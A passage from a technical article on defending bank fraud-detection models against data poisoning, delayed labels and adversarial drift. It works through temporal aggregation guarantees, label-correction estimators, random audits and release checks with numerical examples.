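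Using fraud labels immediately while waiting for legitimate ones can badly overstate the risk. A shop that opened last month, for example, can appear to have a 100% fraud rate because none of its payments are old enough to be labeled legitimate. Older genuine payments of the same kind would lower that rate.

### Letting models from different months vote

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, describe a poisoning attack by its timing instead of its number of rows. If data collection ends at t_end, and the poisoned rows have dates from t_first to t_last, then

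earliness = t_end − t_first + 1 and duration = t_last − t_first + 1.

If a bank trains on data up to the end of June, an attack that poisons rows in March and April has an earliness of four months and a duration of two months.

Temporal aggregation, a defence against poisoning, trains one new model in each period on the latest n periods of data and leaves the older models unchanged. The latest k models then vote on each record. An attacker can add any number of rows but can influence only the models whose training data overlaps with the attack.

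For two classes, the guarantee is a matter of counting. Take a payment that the vote declines. Let m be the largest number of models the attack could have reached, and let F and L be the votes for fraud and legitimate among the rest. If ties count as legitimate, the attack can't have changed the decision as long as

F > L + m.

Wang and Feizi prove one theorem for earliness and one for duration. An attack with an earliness of τ periods can affect only the newest τ models, so m = τ. An attack with a duration of τ periods can affect at most τ + n − 1 consecutive models, and the inequality must hold wherever that sequence starts. In both cases, m can't exceed k.

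Suppose 12 monthly models, each trained on one month of data, vote 10 to 2 for fraud, and the two dissenting votes come from the oldest models. An attack that began three months ago leaves nine models untouched, and they vote 7 to 2. The decision is safe even if the three affected models all vote against fraud, because 7 is more than 2 + 3. If the attack began four months ago, the untouched models vote 6 to 2, and the decision is no longer guaranteed because 6 is not more than 2 + 4. The limit on the attack's duration is also three months. If each model were trained on three months of data and the votes were the same, a two-month attack could affect four models, so the limit on duration would fall to one month.

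Wang and Feizi tested models that sort news headlines into 41 categories. They used 191,939 headlines from 2012 to 2017 and tested the models on the 91,329 from the last 35 months. With 24 monthly models, a sizable share of the test headlines had guarantees against attacks that started up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Accuracy fell little from its normal level of only 54%. A single headline model also did best with one month of data, whereas XGBoost did better with three months than with one on the bank transfers that Amekoe and colleagues studied. Getting the guarantee might therefore reduce a bank's accuracy more than the headline results suggest.

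Late labels weaken the guarantee in a way the headlines couldn't show. The theorems assume that an attacker can't choose a row's date. A bank dates each payment itself, but someone can file a false dispute today about a purchase from last autumn. If the bank then retrains the autumn model, the attacker has altered a row that is older than his attack. Dating each row by its latest label change would close this gap, but it would also send honest late reports to a newer model.

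Unreported fraud is harder to deal with because the attack can continue indefinitely. Once it has lasted longer than the period the voting models cover, it may have affected all of them, and the theorems no longer give any guarantee. In practice the vote may still be unaffected, since a few wrong labels a month might not change any model's decision.

The biggest drawback for a bank is the slow response to new evasions. If only models trained after an evasion began can detect it, 13 of the 24 must be new before the vote declines the payments. With monthly training, that takes over a year, even if every label arrives immediately. Training models weekly would shorten the wait to 13 weeks but also shrink the guarantees from months to weeks.

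A bank could avoid this by letting a recently trained model add declines but not overrule the vote's declines. Frauds mislabelled as legitimate in the recent data then couldn't cause the system to approve cases that the older models vote to decline. False alarms would rise, though, and false disputes could still cause the newer model to block honest customers.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) continues this line of research with guarantees against online poisoning by attackers who adapt.

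### Correcting for reports that haven't arrived

In the example with 1,200 payments, the bank can estimate how many frauds got through from the 108 reports it has so far. Each of these frauds has a 2/3 chance of ever being reported, and for those that will be, the chance that the report has already come is 27% over this month. The chance of a label so far is therefore q = 2/3 × 0.27 = 0.18, which gives an estimate of 108/0.18 = 600 frauds, the true number.

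Dhama's label-recovery estimator builds on this kind of weighting. In its simple form, it replaces each payment's label with

u = f + (O/q) · (y − f).

Here f is an existing model's estimate of the probability of fraud, y is the label, O is 1 if the bank has the label and 0 if not, and q is the probability that the bank has it. The next model trains on u, which equals f when the label is missing. When the bank has the label, the formula corrects f by the model's error, and the correction is larger for kinds of payment that are seldom labelled. Dhama proves that the average of the u values approaches the true fraud rate if either f or q is correct.

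For the proof to hold, every kind of payment must have some chance of getting a label, so the method can't recover the fraud rate in a merchant category that a bank always blocks. The bank must also know how often its labels are wrong, and fraudulent and genuine payments with the same recorded details must be equally likely to get a label.

Disputes don't meet that last condition, because a genuine payment almost never leads to a report. In the example, the 108 reports cover 9% of the payments. Even if f is exactly right at 0.5 and q at 0.18, the average of u is 0.5 + (0.09/0.18) × 0.5 = 0.75, when only half the payments are fraudulent. Dhama suggests estimating the reporting rate as the share of approved payments that eventually get a fraud report, which would lower q to 0.09 and raise the estimate to 100%. The plain division by q avoids this error, and the full formula needs confirmed legitimate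 labels as well as confirmed frauds.

An attacker who influences reporting can mislead either version. If he takes small amounts that only a sixth of victims report, 27 reports arrive instead of 108, and a bank that still uses q = 0.18 estimates 150 frauds instead of 600. He can also exploit the weights with false disputes. Twenty of them count as 111 frauds at q = 0.18, so forged labels do the most damage where honest labels are scarcest. Dhama restricts the method to fraud by outsiders because cardholders who defraud their own bank decide for themselves what to dispute. A criminal who answers the bank's messages from a victim's phone has similar control over the labels.

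Dhama also calculates how long to wait before training on corrected labels. The error for a wait of Δ days is A/p(Δ) + νΔ plus a constant, where p(Δ) is the share of reports that have arrived, ν is the speed at which fraud changes, and A is how much the missing labels matter. In an example for a typical card network, with A = 0.0308, ν = 0.001 a day and an average delay of 33 days, Dhama concludes that the bank should train immediately.

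That conclusion comes from using an approximation outside its valid range. With no wait, p is zero and the first term is infinite, so zero can't be the best choice. Minimising the same formula exactly gives a wait of about 31 days, or about 10 if fraud changes ten times as fast. For uncorrected labels, Dhama puts the wait at 77 days or more, so correcting them would still save weeks if the method's assumptions held. The work is theoretical and includes no test on real payments. A bank can check its delay curve by estimating last spring's fraud rate from the labels it had after 30, 60 and 90 days. If the corrected estimates disagree, the curve is probably wrong.

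### Buying labels at random

A bank can check a random sample of payments for fraud to get labels that don't depend on whether anyone complains. The cost depends on how the bank checks them.

The earlier model flags 4,200 payments in a million, a third of them fraudulent. If a bank with a million payments a day approves a random 1% of the payments it would have declined, 42 go through each day. About 14 are frauds, which cost €1,400 at €100 each. The other 28 are genuine, and approving them saves €280 if a false alarm costs €10. The net cost is €1,120 a day, or €33,600 a month. If two thirds of the frauds are reported, this yields about 280 fraud labels a month at €120 each. A thief gains little from the policy, because a 1% chance of €100 is worth €1 on average and a card costs €20.

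Phoning the cardholders is cheaper than random approval. They can tell the bank whether they attempted a payment it declined, and 42 calls a day at an assumed €5 each cost €210. Random approval makes more sense for lenders, because a phone call can't establish whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. But it costs lenders far more, since each default may lose thousands of euros, and the label takes a year or more to arrive. A lender can limit the sample to small loans, but then it doesn't learn whether applicants rejected for large loans would have repaid.

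Evasive frauds are among the approved payments, where random calls rarely find fraud. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, a bank needs about 3/ρ calls, where ρ is the share of frauds among the payments it samples from. The model in this example misses 600 frauds among roughly 996,000 approved payments, so ρ is 0.06% and the bank needs about 5,000 calls, costing €25,000. In a segment where an attack has raised ρ to 3%, it needs only about 100 calls, costing €500. The bank should therefore make most of its calls in segments with slow labels or high evasion rates, and a few everywhere else.

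Audits also supply what Dhama's formula lacks, because they confirm genuine payments as well as frauds and the bank sets q itself. The bank has to keep secret which payments it selects, and it should confirm them through a channel that malware on the cardholder's phone can't answer. It should also keep some audited payments out of training so it can test new models on them.

### Predicting the model's mistakes

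*Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, by Sethi, Gupta and colleagues at Mastercard, presents PRODEM, a method that trains a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. The first model is XGBoost. The second is a larger neural network that reads the same inputs and learns to imitate the first model's output and to estimate the chance that the first model's decision is wrong. When that chance is high, a flagged payment counts as an estimated false alarm and an approved payment counts as an estimated missed fraud. PRODEM raises an alert if estimated false alarms grow by more than 25%, or if the estimated share of fraud value caught falls below 75% of its starting level.

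The data covered nine months from two large card issuers. One dataset had over 3 million transactions a month, and 0.42% of the approved ones were fraudulent. The other had about 5 million accounts, 0.91% of them fraudulent. XGBoost was trained on the first two months and the second model on the third, which left six months for testing.

| | Transactions | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted errors that were real | 66% | 68% |
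| Real errors that it predicted | 64% | 65% |
| Month of PRODEM's first alert | 4 | 4 |
| Month of first alert, other methods | 5–6 | 5–6 |
| Actual rise in false alarms by month 6 | 201% | 173% |
| Estimated rise | 170% | 144% |
| Actual fall in share of fraud value caught | 55.6% | 32.4% |
| Estimated fall | 34.1% | 51.3% |

The estimates moved in the right direction and were fairly accurate for false alarms. For the value of fraud caught, they were too high on one dataset and too low on the other. The published formula for that measure also divides by the value of all true frauds, which a bank doesn't know until the labels arrive.

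The lead of a month or more over other methods is also less certain than it looks. The second model needs the third month's labels, and Sethi and colleagues put the label delay at one to six months, but their design leaves no gap for it. With a six-month delay, the last of those labels would arrive just as the six months of testing ended.

This experiment did not include attacks on the models. A network trained on XGBoost's ordinary mistakes may miss a new evasion, because its inputs are the same fields the attacker has made look normal. But the attacker does have to evade this network as well, so a bank that uses such a monitor should run the frauds from its evasion tests through it and count how many it marks as likely errors.

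### Drift alarms that attackers can set off or avoid

Drift is a change over time in the data or in the relationship between the data and the correct class. Many drift detectors track the model's error rate, so late labels delay detection. The error rate can also rise when the model has not become worse. If frauds double from 2,000 to 4,000 per million payments and the model still catches 70%, its errors rise from 3,400 to about 3,990, or 17%. Prati and de Faria monitor recall and the share of legitimate cases that the model passes, neither of which changes in this example. When only the class shares changed, their detector raised no excess false alarms, while detectors based on the error rate did. But while labels are missing, evasion distorts their estimates of these measures, as explained earlier.

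Attackers can also interfere with drift alarms. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) explain that false data can make a system adapt to a change that never happened, slow its response to a real change, or use up the labelling budget. They tested five established detectors on 12 data streams, including network intrusion and botnet traffic. With 5% or 10% of labels flipped, the classifiers that relied on these detectors got worse but remained usable. At higher rates, up to 25%, many came close to random guessing. Their own detector, designed to discount suspicious records, showed no sharp decline.

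A payment fraudster can't flip 5% of a bank's labels. The study's other attack, which inserts batches of 250 records that resemble a genuine new pattern, is closer to what a group might manage. A fraud ring could make a few hundred strange but harmless payments to set off an alarm. If the alarm starts an automatic retraining, the bank immediately trains on its least reliable labels, including those on the ring's undetected frauds. An alarm should therefore lead to audits before any retraining.

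Real changes can also go unnoticed. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that common detection methods miss certain patterns of drift. A monitor that compares each month only with the one before can miss a slow change, which is easier to see if the monitor also compares each month with the same month a year earlier. Good results against attacks on the classifier don't show that the drift detector is robust too. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that, in malware detection, attacks on classifiers work differently against drift detectors, so a bank should test the two together.

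### Signals that need no labels

| Signal | What it can reveal | How an attacker can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | A cluster of payments just below the threshold | Give the frauds ordinary low scores |
| Distribution of each field | Unusual amounts, hours or countries | Copy the values of genuine payments |
| Disagreement between two models | Records that exploit a weakness in one | Use records that look normal to both |
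| Links between payments | Many cards that share a device or pay one account | Obtain more devices and accounts |

An attacker who imitates normal records can avoid triggering most of these signals because his frauds are few compared with normal payments. Suppose 50 frauds a day fall into a range of scores that normally contains 10,000 payments a day. Chance alone moves that number by about 100 a day, and weekends and paydays move it much more. In a segment with 100 payments a day, 50 extra frauds would be obvious. But a bank that watches 1,000 small segments, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, gets about ten false alarms a day.

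Links between payments are the hardest to hide because the attacker has to send the money somewhere. Avoiding these links also requires extra accounts, each of which costs the attacker money.

### Checks before a new model goes live

Before each release, the bank can score last week's payments with the new model and with one it froze six months ago, then check the payments that the old model flags and the new one would approve. Suppose there are 900 of them. The new model may have correctly learned that such payments are legitimate, or it may have learned to approve them from frauds mislabelled as legitimate. To find out, the bank phones the cardholders for 100 of the 900 payments. About a third of the old model's flags are normally frauds, so if the bank finds only five frauds among the 100, the new model is probably better, but if it finds 40, it should stop the release.

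The bank should make this comparison separately for each segment, because 40 newly approved frauds at one merchant can go unnoticed in a total of 900 payments. If one segment looks suspicious, the bank can keep the frozen model there and release the new one everywhere else. The frozen model may not be safe either, because it may have learned from an earlier part of the same attack.

Wang and Feizi point out that their theorems on temporal aggregation also apply to data that may already be poisoned. For any approved payment, the bank can therefore also use the votes to calculate how long a past attack must have lasted to change the decision. Approvals that a one-month attack could have caused are good candidates for an audit.

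### When the labels arrive

Once reports show that an attack has succeeded, the bank has to find the attack's other payments in the training data. It can search for payments that share a receiving account, device or merchant with the confirmed frauds, or that have similar values. The search should go back well before the earliest reported fraud, because earlier ones may have gone unreported.

Removing every suspicious row from the training data is unsafe. In the example with 1,200 payments, 492 frauds are hidden among the 1,092 payments without a report. Deleting all 1,092 leaves only the 108 known frauds, and the next model would block genuine customers. If the bank audits 200 of the 1,092 at random, it should find about 90 frauds and 110 genuine payments. It can keep those 200 with their confirmed labels, weight them to represent all 1,092, and leave out the other 892.

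The bank then recomputes the aggregated features without the known frauds, trains a new model from scratch and repeats the release checks. Going back to an old model doesn't repair the features, so a victim's 30-day average would still include the thefts. Temporal aggregation makes it quicker to remove the attack's influence. If each model was trained on one month of data and the attack affected three months, the bank can drop three models from the vote the same day and retrain them later. Wang and Feizi suggest that if defenders can reverse attacks soon after they succeed, attackers will have to repeat the long preparation for each new attack.

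Rolling back to an older model stops the attack sooner than retraining, but the older model can miss more fraud overall. Suppose the current model catches 10% of the attack's 50 daily frauds and 70% of the bank's 2,000 other daily frauds, while a model from before the attack catches 60% of the attack frauds and 55% of the others. Using the old model for all payments would stop another 25 attack frauds a day but miss another 300 of the others. If the attack is confined to a segment with 40 of the other frauds a day, using the old model only there would stop the same 25 and miss only six more of the others.
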